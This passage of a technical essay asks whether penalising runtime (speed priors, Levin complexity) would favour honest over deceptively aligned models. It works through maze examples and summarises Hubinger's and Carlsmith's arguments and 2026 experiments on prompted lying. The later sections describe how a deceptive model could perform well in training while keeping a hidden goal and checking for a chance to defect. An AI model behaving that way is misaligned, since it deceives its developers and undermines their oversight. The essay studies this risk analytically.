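2. Build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, use the fast program to find out which next bit the prior considers more likely, and add the other one.
3. This procedure is itself a polynomial-time program for the sequence, so the prior's predictor should make only a logarithmic number of mistakes on it.
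4. But the sequence goes against the prediction at every step, so the predictor is wrong every time, which is a contradiction.

Any predictor that succeeds on every polynomial-time sequence must therefore take longer than polynomial time. A predictor can be faster if it only has to succeed on some of these sequences. Filan and colleagues mention a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which runs in polynomial time but requires the user to limit the length and runtime of the programs it considers in advance. It has no guarantee for data that need more time than the limit allows. K^t and Kt differ in the same way, since only K^t sets a fixed time limit, and here the limit makes prediction faster.

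### Levin search over network weights

Schmidhuber used a method very similar to GUESS to find neural networks several years before he defined the speed prior. In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), he searched for short, fast programs that write out a network's weights, instead of adjusting the weights by gradient descent.

In one task, a network with 100 inputs and a single layer of 100 weights has to count how many of its inputs are 1. The only fully correct solution sets every weight to 1, but countless other settings fit the three training examples equally well. Gradient descent changes only the weights whose inputs were 1 in some example, and the examples don't force it to the right values. But a program that sets all 100 weights to the same number is very short.

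In *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020) repeated the experiment with a deterministic version of the search, which tries programs in a fixed order. The programs use 13 basic instructions, such as adding, jumping and writing a weight. After 74 runs, the search had found two four-number programs that fit the examples, and both were also correct on all other inputs. One of them writes out the number stored at its own first position, which is a 1, and jumps back to the start. In a harder task, each weight had to equal its position in the list. The search took 34,341 runs to find an eight-number program, which was also fully correct. When they replaced two of the instructions with ones that must also specify which weight to read or write, the same task took 227,417 runs. The choice of language matters only up to a constant in theory, but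 it made a large difference to this search.

These experiments support the idea that short programs generalise well, but they provide little evidence about fast ones. The replication allowed every program at least 512 steps, and the successful ones needed between 201 and 305, so the runtime limit served to stop endless loops, and length decided which solution came first. Runtime had more of an effect in cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs*, an undated reimplementation that searches directly for a program that counts the ones in its input. The successful program has 15 bits and needs 402 steps, so the search could not find it until phase 24, when 15-bit programs first get 2^9 = 512 steps. The search tried 770,603 programs and took about a second on a laptop.

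The 1997 paper describes its tasks as toy problems and says that much remained to be done before large applications were feasible. Schaul and Schmidhuber explained the difficulty in *Towards Practical Universal Search* (2010). If the best program is 50 bits long, Levin's search is slowed by a factor of about 10^15. They suggested giving short codes to instructions that are useful for the problem at hand. The more this speeds up the search, the more the language favours one kind of problem.

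Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber took this approach in the same year, in *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*. They described a network's weights as a sum of a few wave-like patterns, much as image compression does, rather than with a general program. On its eighth attempt, their search found a network that balances a pole on a moving cart and can be fully described in 7 bits. Balancing two poles without information about their speed took over 1.2 million attempts and 26 bits.

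They also tested networks that had to remember a signal while moving down a corridor. A network of seven neurons could handle corridors of 5, 50 and 1,000 rooms, while one with only four neurons failed on the two longer corridors. The larger network generalised better and had the shorter description, at 19 bits compared with 21. The search went through networks by their number of neurons, bits and patterns, with no separate penalty for runtime, so it reflected description length more than the speed prior.

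Recent work in this line is mostly theoretical. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) cites the 1997 search as notable early work, but says that neither it nor related theories lead directly to practical, scalable ways of training networks. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) is more closely related to the earlier work. It analyses AI agents as a form of Levin search and uses a distribution closely related to both speed priors. In this analysis, a trained model guides the search by making good solutions more probable. If training shortens the model's description of a solution by 20 bits, the search finds it about a million (2^20) times as fast.

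Silva (2026) proves a limit on such savings in *The program is still there*. The result covers searches whose only information about a candidate program is its score, meaning how much of the target sequence the program reproduces. Under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge about the solution's structure removes at most one bit of search, which at best halves the search time. A search for a 50-bit program can become practical only if something else supplies a large part of those 50 bits.

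### The loose use of the term

In writing on AI alignment, "speed prior" often means any tendency or penalty that favours networks that do less computation, without a particular formula. The AI Alignment Forum post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* uses the term this way. It considers the claim that a deceptive model has to do extra thinking alongside its task, and that a "sharp" speed prior might prevent this.

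Doubling a program's computation counts as much as adding one bit to its length under S_Kt, and only half a bit under S_Fast, so neither prior is sharp in this sense. A developer could instead penalise every step or forbid computation above some limit. Either method could rule out a program that S_Fast and S_Kt barely penalise, but the theorems about those priors would not apply to it.

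## The exchange rate between length and runtime, worked through on mazes

Levin complexity, the speed priors and a penalty on every step all add a charge for time to a program's length. They differ in how high the charge is and how it grows, but one formula covers them:

cost(p) = |p| + λ × f(t)

Here |p| is the program's length in bits, t is its runtime, f is a function that increases with t, and λ is the weight on runtime. If f(t) is log t, λ is the number of bits added per doubling of the runtime. Levin complexity sets λ to 1, and description length sets it to 0. S_Fast counts length twice, so it ranks programs as a λ of 1/2 would. If f(t) is t, λ is the number of bits added per step. A cap on runtime is the extreme case, where f is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it.

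Suppose program A is shorter and program B is faster. Setting their costs equal and solving for λ gives the break-even price:

λ* = (|B| − |A|) / (f(t_A) − f(t_B))

The numerator is the number of extra bits B needs, and the denominator is the time those bits save. A has the lower combined score for length and runtime at any exchange rate below λ*, and B has the lower score above it. The formula uses only the differences between the two programs, so shared code, such as instructions for reading the input, doesn't affect the choice. A program that is both shorter and faster than another has the lower score at every exchange rate.

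### Three programs for 200 mazes

Suppose the training data consist of 200 mazes, each solved by a series of 40 left or right turns. The network receives a map of a maze and has to output the turns. Consider three programs that could do this, with invented round numbers for their lengths and worst-case runtimes on a single maze.

Blind search tries every sequence of 40 turns until one reaches the exit. The program is 2,000 bits long, mostly code for reading the map and following a route. If each attempt counts as one step, it takes up to 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion.

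Breadth-first search explores outward from the start, one junction further at a time, and marks each junction so that it never explores one twice. The marking brings the program to 2,500 bits, but the search takes only 2^12 (4,096) steps. It is this fast because the maze has only about a thousand junctions. Most of the 2^40 possible series of turns run into dead ends or return to junctions that other routes have already reached.

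The third program is a table of routes. It stores 40 bits for each of the 200 mazes, 8,000 in total, and uses another 2,000 to recognise the maze and print its route. It is therefore 10,000 bits long, and it runs in 2^10, or 1,024, steps.

Both searches are goal-pursuing solutions, since they represent an objective, reaching the exit, and look for a route that achieves it. The table is a heuristic solution. Their costs under various charges are as follows:

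| Charge for time | Blind search | Breadth-first search | Table of routes | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (length alone) | 2,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 | Blind |
| 1 bit per doubling (Kt) | 2,040 | 2,512 | 10,010 | Blind |
| 20 bits per doubling | 2,800 | 2,740 | 10,200 | Breadth-first |
| 300 bits per doubling | 14,000 | 6,100 | 13,000 | Breadth-first |
| 4,000 bits per doubling | 162,000 | 50,500 | 50,000 | Table |
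| 1 bit per 2^20 steps | 1,050,576 | 2,500 | 10,000 | Breadth-first |
| 1 bit per step | 1.1 trillion | 6,596 | 11,024 | Breadth-first |
| 3 bits per step | 3.3 trillion | 14,788 | 13,072 | Table |
| Cap of 2^20 steps | excluded | 2,500 | 10,000 | Breadth-first |
| Cap of 2^11 steps | excluded | excluded | 10,000 | Table |

The break-even formula gives the exchange rates at which the programs' ranking changes. The table is 8,000 bits longer than blind search and saves 30 doublings of runtime, so under a logarithmic runtime penalty it scores better than blind search only above 8,000/30, or about 267 bits per doubling. Just above that rate, breadth-first search scores best of the three. It overtakes blind search at 500/28, or about 18 bits per doubling, and stays ahead of the table up to 7,500/2, or 3,750.

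If each step of runtime adds a fixed number of bits to a program's score, breadth-first search beats blind search once that number exceeds about one bit per 2.2 billion steps. The table beats breadth-first search above 7,500/3,072, or about 2.4 bits per step. If runtime is capped instead, the table is the shortest program that finishes in time only when the cap is at least 2^10 steps but below 2^12. No program finishes in time under a lower cap.

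### Why Levin complexity rarely changes the verdict

Under Levin complexity, a trillion steps add 40 bits to blind search's score, and a thousand steps add 10 bits to the table's. This 30-bit advantage is too small to offset the table's 8,000 extra bits of length.

Realistic runtimes would change this very little. A computer that performs 2^60 steps a second, about a billion billion, would take about 35,000 years to perform 2^100. The logarithm of any feasible runtime is therefore at most about 100, so Levin complexity can rank a longer feasible program ahead of a shorter one only if their lengths differ by less than about 100 bits, roughly a dozen characters of text. Under S_Fast, the limit is about 50 bits. Kolmogorov expected a change of programming language to shift lengths by hundreds of bits, so the choice of language can matter more than the entire runtime term.

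Replacing description length with Levin complexity therefore changes very little in an argument that training favours short programs. It excludes programs that never finish, and it can decide close cases, such as the tie between storing one 40-bit combination and searching for it blindly. But a preference for speed would steer training away from goal-pursuing solutions only if the penalty were much larger than one bit per doubling of runtime.

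### The form of the charge

A linear penalty of one bit per 2^20 steps is milder than Levin complexity for short runs but much harsher for long ones. It adds practically nothing for a program that runs for a thousand steps, and only 0.004 bits for breadth-first search. For blind search, it adds more than a million bits, which no saving in length could offset here.

The two penalties differ because a logarithmic penalty grows more slowly the longer a program runs, so the programs that waste the most time are penalized least for each additional step. Under Levin complexity, a program that has run for 2^12 steps can run for another 4,096 before its penalty rises by one bit. After 2^40 steps, it can run for another 1.1 trillion.

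A linear penalty on runtime works more like a cap on extra steps, and the cap rises with the number of bits a program saves. Blind search is 8,000 bits shorter than the table. At one bit per 2^20 steps, that saving offsets 8,000 × 2^20 extra steps, or about 8.4 billion, but blind search needs over a trillion. A saving of only 80 bits would offset about 84 million extra steps.

Knowing only that training "penalises runtime" is therefore not enough to predict which program it selects. A penalty of one bit per doubling of runtime selects blind search, while a penalty of one bit per million steps selects breadth-first search. Either penalty would have to be far higher to select the table.

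### Wasteful search goes first

As the weight on runtime rises from zero, the program with the best combined score for length and runtime is first blind search, then breadth-first search and finally the table. Breadth-first search stays best over a wide range. The highest linear weight at which it is best is more than five billion times the lowest. With a logarithmic weight the ratio is about 210, and with a cap it is 2^28.

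Hubinger and colleagues expected a time penalty to disfavour goal-pursuing solutions because it favours heuristics worked out in advance, during training. In the maze example, the penalty does push in that direction. Breadth-first search's total is 7,500 bits smaller than the table's with no time penalty, and 4,428 bits smaller at one bit per step. But most penalties large enough to change which program is favoured only replace a slow search with a fast one. This may be unwelcome to someone worried about networks that pursue goals, since the network still searches for ways to reach its goal and has become better at it.

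A program that does some searching can still beat the table at exchange rates where the table beats breadth-first search. Suppose a fourth program stores the first 32 turns of each route and tries all 256 possible endings. It is 8,400 bits long and takes 1,280 steps, including looking up the stored turns. At three bits per step, its total is 12,240 bits, compared with 13,072 for the table and 14,788 for breadth-first search. The change from searching to storing can therefore be gradual, and a network in between would be hard to classify as one or the other.

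### More mazes

The table is expensive because it needs a separate entry for every maze, whereas a search program stays the same length however many mazes there are. To see how much this matters, suppose the number of mazes changes but each still has 40 unrelated turns and all runtimes per maze stay the same:

| Mazes | Length of the table in bits | Table beats blind search above (bits per doubling) | Table beats breadth-first search above (bits per step) |
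|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,040 | 1.3 | any price |
| 10 | 2,400 | 13 | any price |
| 20 | 2,800 | 27 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 267 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 402,000 | 13,333 | 130 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,002,000 | 1.3 million | 13,000 |

With up to 12 mazes, the table is both shorter and faster than breadth-first search, so no penalty on length and runtime, whatever its form, could make breadth-first search the better choice. With a million mazes, the table is better only if each step of runtime counts as much as at least about 13,000 bits of program length.

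The break-even exchange rate, in bits per doubling of runtime, grows in proportion to the number of mazes. Storing one more turn of every route adds one bit per maze, or N bits for N mazes, and halves the number of routes that blind search has to try on each maze, which saves one doubling. Storing turns is therefore worthwhile only if a doubling counts for more than N bits. The figures in the table are a third higher because looking up a route takes 2^10 steps, so storing the complete routes saves only 30 of the 40 doublings.

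This result depends on counting the time for a single maze. If the penalty applies to every step across all the mazes, each new maze adds 40 bits to the table and 3,072 steps to breadth-first search's extra runtime. The break-even penalty then never rises above 40/3,072, or about one bit per 77 steps, however many mazes there are. Adding mazes favours search when runtime is limited on each input, but beyond a few dozen mazes it has little effect when the penalty is linear in total runtime.

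The example also favours search because the routes have no pattern. Suppose a 100-bit rule, such as "turn towards the exit", gives the right turn 90% of the time. A program could then use the rule and store only the exceptions, which takes about 0.47 bits per turn instead of one. The table shrinks from 10,000 bits to about 5,850, and it overtakes breadth-first search at 1.1 bits per step instead of 2.4. If the rule is right 99% of the time, the break-even rate falls to 0.08 bits per step. If the rule always works, the program needs no stored routes and is both shorter and faster than breadth-first search. This fits Vendrov's view that search has its best chance on tasks with few regularities, such as randomised mazes.

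### The 2019 model with numbers

Hubinger and colleagues' model of varied tasks leads to the same dependence on N. Training has P bits of optimization to spend and chooses x*, the amount of built-in search x that maximises (P − f(x))/N + x, the total for each of the N variants. (Here f(x) is the cost of building that search during training and has nothing to do with the runtime charge above.)

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is 5x². The best x is where the slope of f equals N, so 10x = N.

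- With 10 mazes, x* is 1. The network gets about 1,000 bits of optimization per maze, almost all of them from training.
- With 200 mazes, x* is 20. Building the search costs 2,000 bits, and the other 8,000 provide 40 bits per maze, for a total of 60. Without search, each maze would get 50.
- With 400 mazes, x* is 40. The total is 45 bits per maze, compared with 25 without search.

Picking out one route from 2^40 takes 40 bits. Training could supply those bits for each of 200 mazes without any search in the network, but it can't for 400, so the network then has to do some of the searching itself.

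The network's limited computing power sets a maximum for x. If that maximum is 12 bits, the total for 400 mazes falls from 45 bits to about 35, which is too few to find a correct route. A limit on runtime restricts search much less if the network has learned an efficient method. In 2^12 steps, blind search can choose among 2^12 routes, which gives 12 bits, while breadth-first search can find the one correct route out of 2^40.

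Hubinger and colleagues also assume that the effort needed to build a search procedure hardly depends on N, because the same general method works on every variant. They concede that N is vague, since one can divide an environment into variants at several levels of detail. Two hundred mazes that share a layout but have different dead ends might count as 200 variants or as one.

They illustrate this with plants and animals. Evolution has to spread its optimization over all the situations a plant may meet, so the plant's fixed responses must be simple. An animal with a nervous system can work out what to do in its current situation. If variety has the same effect on networks, developers could reduce the pressure towards search by training many systems on narrow tasks instead of one system on everything.

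### When speed is nearly all that counts

A large enough penalty on runtime selects the table, but the table has no stored route for a maze outside the original 200, while either search program would find one. Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper, argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that this is a general problem with penalizing runtime heavily.

His example is a simulation of perfect spheres that bounce inside a cube. During training, most spheres collide only with their close neighbours. A short program applies one collision rule to every pair of spheres. A faster program checks only the local collisions that occurred in training, and it fails once the spheres start to mix.

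With 1,000 spheres there are 499,500 pairs to check at every moment of the simulation. If each sphere has ten neighbours, the faster program checks only 5,000. This hundredfold saving lowers Levin complexity by less than 7 bits, so the general rule still has the lower total unless the list of neighbours adds even fewer bits than that. If each step counted as one bit instead, the saving would be almost half a million bits. An intermediate solution, much like breadth-first search in the mazes, is to divide the cube into cells and compare each sphere only with those currently in its own and adjacent cells. This is nearly as fast as a fixed list and still works after the spheres have mixed, provided they are small enough for the cells.

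Hubinger describes a similar failure with loops. A program can save time by writing out each repetition of a loop instead of counting and checking when to stop, but it then fails on any input that needs more repetitions than any training example did. A maze program that writes out 40 turns this way can't solve a maze with 41.

More varied training data would help, because if many spheres mix during training, the fast program has to handle distant collisions too. Hubinger also notes that a program that treats collisions locally can still generalise to new positions within a region. He adds that the comparison with a pure preference for short programs is unfair because nobody can implement such a preference.

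Looking up a stored answer is sometimes slower than computing it. A commenter on the essay points out that an electronic circuit needs about log n layers of gates to look up one of n entries, so a table with a million entries needs about 20. Determining whether a number is odd takes only one operation, on its last bit, however many numbers a table would have to cover. Signals also have to travel to the stored entry. If the entries fill a cube, the longest distance grows with the cube root of their number, so storing a thousand times as many makes it ten times as long. Hubinger replies that realistic tasks are rarely so easy that computing the answer is quicker than looking it up.

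Experiments on model size are a further reason for caution. In a pattern called double descent, larger networks first do better on new data, then worse as they become just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then better again beyond that size. Larger networks need more computation, so choosing the one that fits the data with the fewest total operations would select roughly the worst size. Another commenter objects that the experiments usually vary a network's width, which leaves the number of layers unchanged. Hubinger accepts that penalizing depth looks more promising, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well.

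### What price would be right?

Many optimists about speed priors argue only that some mixture of speed and length would favour safe models. Hubinger calls this "hardly comforting" without a way to find that mixture. Weighting programs only by runtime doesn't avoid the choice. If programs can contain any amount of code that never runs, infinitely many of them stop within a few steps, so their weights would add up to infinity and couldn't form a probability distribution.

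Evidence from nature conflicts on how heavily to penalize runtime. Compared with a computer, the human brain has a great deal of readily accessible memory but performs consecutive steps slowly, so whatever it learns has to suit a high penalty on runtime. Fundamental physics fits a low penalty better. The equations of the standard model of particle physics fit on a page, but simulating quantum systems from them takes enormous amounts of computation, and Hubinger sees no evidence that nature uses the known shortcuts. He suggests that a preference for speed may still work well for predicting living things and anything else that evolved to save energy. If so, no single value of λ is right for every subject a network has to learn about.

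### How slow does search have to be?

The break-even runtime penalty also depends on the best available search, which may be much faster than the obvious one. If we had compared the table only with blind search, we would have concluded that even a tiny linear penalty on runtime rules out goal pursuit. Breadth-first search changes that conclusion because it needs 2^28 times fewer steps.

For harder problems, complexity theory might provide a minimum runtime. A standard example is 3-SAT, where the input is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three yes-or-no variables to have a stated value. The task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. Many planning problems translate into this form. For a quarter of a century, researchers commonly assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst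 case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant.

The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that takes about

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

steps, as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), along with a proof that a computer had checked. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, also with a computer-checked proof. One of the company's internal models found the core algorithm without human input.

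The exponent still grows with n, but as a fraction of n it shrinks towards zero. Storing a solution to a 3-SAT problem takes up to n bits. Under Levin complexity, the new search's runtime adds a number of bits that eventually becomes a negligible share of n. For large enough problems, searching therefore has a lower Levin complexity than storing, even when there is only one problem to solve. The old hypothesis implied that the bits added for search time could never fall below some fixed share of n.

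The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O, it is 1 when n is 2^16, three quarters when n is 2^64 and one half when n is 2^256. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings how large an input must be before the algorithm improves on trying every possibility. Even the faster of its two versions tries every possibility on all inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions, which is more than any computer could store.

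The result also doesn't help with many other hard problems, such as Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Fortnow notes that translating it into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables for the new algorithm to help, so the best methods still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers. Levin complexity counts that runtime as about n/2 bits, while storing which numbers to use takes n bits, so search already had the lower total on a single large problem. If each step counted as one bit instead, storing the answer would have a much lower total for all but the smallest lists.

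The hypothesis could not provide the runtimes needed for the break-even formula, because it left c unspecified and applied only to sufficiently large n. With 40 variables, 2^(cn) is about a trillion if c is 1 and about 16 if c is 0.1. The hypothesis also did not apply to finding a way through a maze from its map, since breadth-first search takes time roughly proportional to the size of the map. A claim that goal pursuit is too slow for a network to learn therefore has to specify the task, its size and the best search method for it.

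## Honest and deceptive models compared on length and runtime

In the maze example, the table of routes was longer than the search programs but faster. A similar trade-off may arise between an honest model, which stores the goal its developers intended, and a deceptively aligned model, which has a different goal and must infer what training rewards. Storing the intended goal may take more bits, but this inference takes more steps.

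Evan Hubinger made this comparison in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He divides a model into knowledge about the world, a procedure for finding good actions, and a goal. Any model that does well on a wide range of tasks needs much the same knowledge and procedure, so he attributes the differences in length to the goal. An honest model has to encode the training objective or a reliable way of identifying it, and more complicated objectives take more bits. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, however simple, because every such goal gives it the same reason to do well in training.

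The deceptive model also needs information about what training rewards, but Hubinger argues that this needn't add to its length. The model can work it out from its general knowledge each time it runs, so the result exists only in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes for a particular input, not in its weights. The deceptive model therefore needs more computation than an honest one, but not a longer program.

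### Three models with invented numbers

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous post from April 2022, breaks this comparison down into separate terms for length and time. It considers three models that all search for good actions:

- The fast honest model stores a goal that matches the training objective on the training data, and pursues it.
- The simple deceptive model stores only the simplest possible goal. On each input, it works out that doing well in training serves this goal, and then what doing well requires.
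- The fast deceptive model stores both goals and a test for whether training has ended. The result of the test determines which goal it pursues.

| Model | Length | Time on an average input |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | training goal + shared code | read the goal + search for an action |
| Simple deceptive | simplest goal + code linking the task to the wider world + shared code | link the two + work out the training goal + search for an action + plan for the wider world |
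| Fast deceptive | training goal + simplest goal + test + shared code | run the test + read the goal + search for an action |

The post gives no numbers, so suppose the training goal takes 500 bits, the simplest goal 20, the linking code 30 and the test 100. Each model needs 5,000 steps to search for an action. Reading a stored goal takes 10 steps and running the test takes 50. The simple deceptive model needs 10 steps to link the task to the wider world, 200 to work out the training goal and 300 to plan beyond the task.

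| Model | Bits, without the shared code | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | 500 | 5,010 |
| Simple deceptive | 50 | 5,510 |
| Fast deceptive | 620 | 5,060 |

The fast deceptive model is longer and slower than the honest one, so its combined score is higher at every exchange rate. This doesn't depend on the invented numbers, because the deceptive model contains everything in the honest model and more.

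The simple deceptive model is 450 bits shorter than the honest model but takes 500 more steps. It has the lower score if each step adds less than 0.9 bits, or if each doubling of runtime adds less than about 3,300 bits. Under Levin complexity, the extra time adds only 0.14 bits, so the deceptive model's score is almost 450 bits lower.

### Is it cheaper to store a fact or to work it out again?

The anonymous author uses a function g to convert a length in bits into an amount of time that counts as much. Leaving out the smaller terms, the simple deceptive model can beat the honest one only if

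g(c(training goal)) > t(working out the training goal)

where c is length and t is time. (The post prints the inequality the other way round, but its argument requires this direction.) The comparison therefore depends on whether storing a fact costs more than deriving it again on every input.

A fixed function g makes sense if every step adds the same number of bits. At 0.9 bits per step, for example, 450 bits equal 500 steps. Under Levin complexity, no fixed g exists, because a bit equals more steps the longer a program already runs. The author admits in a footnote that the notation is loose.

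The author expects storing a fact to carry a smaller total penalty than deriving it by search, at most reasonable exchange rates between length and runtime, because a search considers several wrong candidates. Chess programs provide some indirect evidence. Programmers keep finding better rules of thumb for choosing which moves to examine, and a few years of such improvements help as much as an exponential increase in computing power. The author calls the intuition vague and suggests measuring the exchange rate on existing models.

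A commenter objects that a capable model can find out what people want with almost no extra effort, since it needs that ability anyway. The author replies that an honest model could use the same ability. Suppose developers train a chatbot to give good customer service. An honest model with the goal "do what people here want" sees that customers want politeness and is polite. A model that wants paperclips must first realise that it can't make many now, that it might be able to later, and that it should therefore do what its overseers want, which is where the honest model started.

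This reply also weakens the argument from length. If the honest model can look up what people want, it doesn't have to store a detailed account, so the two goals may differ in length by only a few bits. The commenter points out that "I want X" is still shorter than "I want to find out what is wanted here". Under Levin complexity, even that small difference could outweigh the extra reasoning.

The post also proposes capping runtime during training. Developers would start with a low cap and raise it gradually until the model performs well. With the numbers above and increases of 100 steps, training would stop at 5,100 steps, too few for the simple deceptive model. The honest model and the fast deceptive model would both fit, and training would favor the honest one because it is shorter. With increases of 1,000 steps, the cap would go from 5,000, where no model fits, to 6,000, where all three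 do. Training would then favor the simple deceptive model because it is the shortest.

The argument covers only models that become deceptive because training prefers their short goals. A model could instead become deceptive by acquiring a wrong goal early in training and keeping that goal once the model understands that training would otherwise change it. The author calls this path dependence and doesn't claim that a preference for speed prevents it.

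### Can goal and search be separated?

All of these sums treat the goal as a part that can be replaced without changing the rest of the model. A commenter on the post doubts that training produces such parts. Nobody knows how to train a general search procedure without built-in goals, and the procedure in the post's pseudocode is itself a goal-pursuing program that training would have to find. If a model's goals consist of many heuristics spread through its search procedure, replacing them would require rebuilding much of the model.

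The author replies that the argument doesn't require a clean separation. Any model that pursues a goal needs some minimum amount of code, and a deceptive one needs additional reasoning. This reply supports the claim about runtime better than the claim about length. If the heuristics for doing a task well are also part of what the model values, a deceptive model can't save bits by leaving them out, because it still needs them to do the task.

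Carlsmith makes a related point by comparing two people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it to be paid at the end so that he can buy paperclips. Carlsmith expects the first to be better at stacking, since his tastes and habits all concern bricks. He considers the argument speculative and gives it little weight.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) adds that a preference for speed might favour a collection of context-specific habits over both deceptive models and models that pursue reward directly. But neither kind of model has to work out every action from its goal. A deceptive model can use the same fast habits in ordinary situations, as long as it recognises when to depart from them, so its extra time might be much less than the 500 steps assumed above.

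### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a hypothetical network with a trillion parameters and 1,000 layers that performs at most about 10,000 serial steps per input. If a deceptive model spends ten of these steps concluding that it should do well in training, and only then starts on the task, it loses about 0.1% of the steps it could have used for the task.

Carlsmith estimates the length of a goal from the number of concepts that a large language model represents. If at most 1% of a trillion parameters represent concepts as complex as honesty, and there are at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes at most a million parameters on average. A model that didn't have to represent honesty as its goal would save at most a millionth of its parameters.

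The percentage of computation lost is 1,000 times the percentage of parameters saved. On this estimate, the deceptive model does worse than the honest one unless saving 1% of parameters matters at least 1,000 times as much as saving 1% of computation. Carlsmith sees no reason to expect that.

He considers even a million parameters too high an estimate of what a deceptive model saves, because it must also understand honesty if training rewards honesty. An honest model only has to mark the concept it already has as its goal. Choosing one of 2^50 concepts takes no more than 50 bits on average, so at one parameter per bit, marking the goal adds at most about 50 parameters. The percentage of computation the deceptive model loses is then 20 million times the percentage of parameters it saves.

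### The same estimate under Levin complexity

Comparing percentages in this way involves an exchange rate of its own. If 1% of the computation is worth 1% of the parameters, then 10,000 steps are worth a trillion parameters, and each step is worth 100 million. Levin complexity instead adds log(10,010/10,000) for the ten extra steps, which is about 0.0014 bits. Counting one bit per parameter, the verdicts are:

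| Charge for time | Bits added by ten steps | Lower total if the goal saves 50 bits | Lower total if it saves a million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin complexity | 0.0014 | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| 1 bit per step | 10 | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| 1,000 bits per step | 10,000 | Honest | Deceptive |
| Equal percentages | 1 billion | Honest | Honest |

Under Levin complexity, the deceptive model ranks ahead of the honest one if it has a net saving of at least one bit. Carlsmith's conclusion requires a much larger penalty on runtime.

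A heavy penalty on runtime has some justification in a network of fixed size. If 10,000 steps are spread over 1,000 layers, ten steps take up one layer, which contains about a billion parameters. A deceptive model that devotes an entire layer to its extra reasoning can't use those parameters for the task.

But the reasoning might need only part of a layer, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the model could do some of it in parallel with the task. If the reasoning used a thousandth of one layer while the rest worked on the task, the loss would be a million parameters, the same as his upper estimate for the saving. The result of the comparison therefore depends on both how many steps the reasoning takes and how much of the network's width it occupies.

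### Extra machinery and slack

The extra reasoning may also add to the program's length. Hubinger assumes that honest and deceptive models can use the same procedure for finding actions, but Carlsmith notes that reasoning about training might need extra parameters. Suppose the deceptive model's simpler goal saves 50 bits, but these parameters take 60. The deceptive model is then both longer and slower, so the honest one scores better however length is weighed against runtime, including under Levin complexity.

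Training might also remove parts of a network that go unused. *The behavioral selection model* describes a deceptive model that pursues reward throughout training. The parts that would make it behave differently in other circumstances do nothing during training, so a network without them would be simpler and perform just as well. The deceptive model could gradually turn into one whose only goal is reward.

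Carlsmith's ten steps cover only the decision to do well in training. A deceptive model also has to keep checking whether circumstances have changed enough for it to stop doing so. Carlsmith thinks the decision could take little computation but is less sure about the checks, especially if people monitor the model closely. If the checks took another 90 steps, the share of computation lost to deception would rise to 1%, which would still add only about 0.014 bits to the model's Levin complexity.

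All these differences may be too small to affect training. Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how far training can fall short of the best possible model. Training with a lot of slack may not distinguish between models that differ by 0.1% in computation or 0.0001% in parameters. Stopping training slightly earlier could matter more than such differences. Carlsmith's best guess is that the disadvantage of extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but he doesn't find either argument very forceful.

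Hubinger guesses that training favours deceptive models by default, but he doesn't know by how much. He suggests that developers could probably overcome a disadvantage of 10 bits, but that 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. If the honest model's only speed advantage were taking ten fewer steps, a penalty of one bit per step would make up 10 bits, and making up 10,000 would require a penalty of 1,000 bits per step.

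### What tests have found

In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) tested whether untruthful answers take more computation. They gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who doesn't care what is true. They then counted the reasoning tokens each model wrote before answering.

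| Model | Fewer tokens for truth than for lies | Fewer tokens for truth than for indifference | Bits Levin complexity adds for lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% | 9.4% | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% | 51.8% | 1.03 |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% | 75.3% | 1.64 |

The last column treats runtime as proportional to the number of reasoning tokens. The Gemma figures include only runs in which the model wrote some reasoning. It skipped reasoning in 28.4% of its truthful runs, compared with 5.8% of its lying runs, so the difference across all runs is larger than 10.3%.

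These overheads are much higher than Carlsmith's 0.1%, but the experiment measured something slightly different. The models were instructed to lie and had no hidden goal from training. Each question also had one true answer and three false ones, so a lying model had to choose among three acceptable answers. Sometimes the models identified the correct answer, ruled it out and then compared the others.

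Morales and colleagues expected the indifferent role to need the least reasoning, since it doesn't require knowing the truth. In two models it needed about as much as lying, and in the third it needed more. Much of the extra reasoning may therefore come from interpreting an unusual role, or from reconciling it with earlier training to be honest. A model that had learned to deceive over a long period of training might not need to do either.

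*Think Before You Lie* (2026), by contrast, found that models became more honest when they reasoned before answering, and that more reasoning increased the effect. Deceptive answers were less stable than honest ones, since small changes to the input, the output or the network's internal values often turned a deceptive answer into an honest one. The content of the reasoning doesn't fully explain the effect, because automated raters that read it predicted deceptive recommendations no better than chance.

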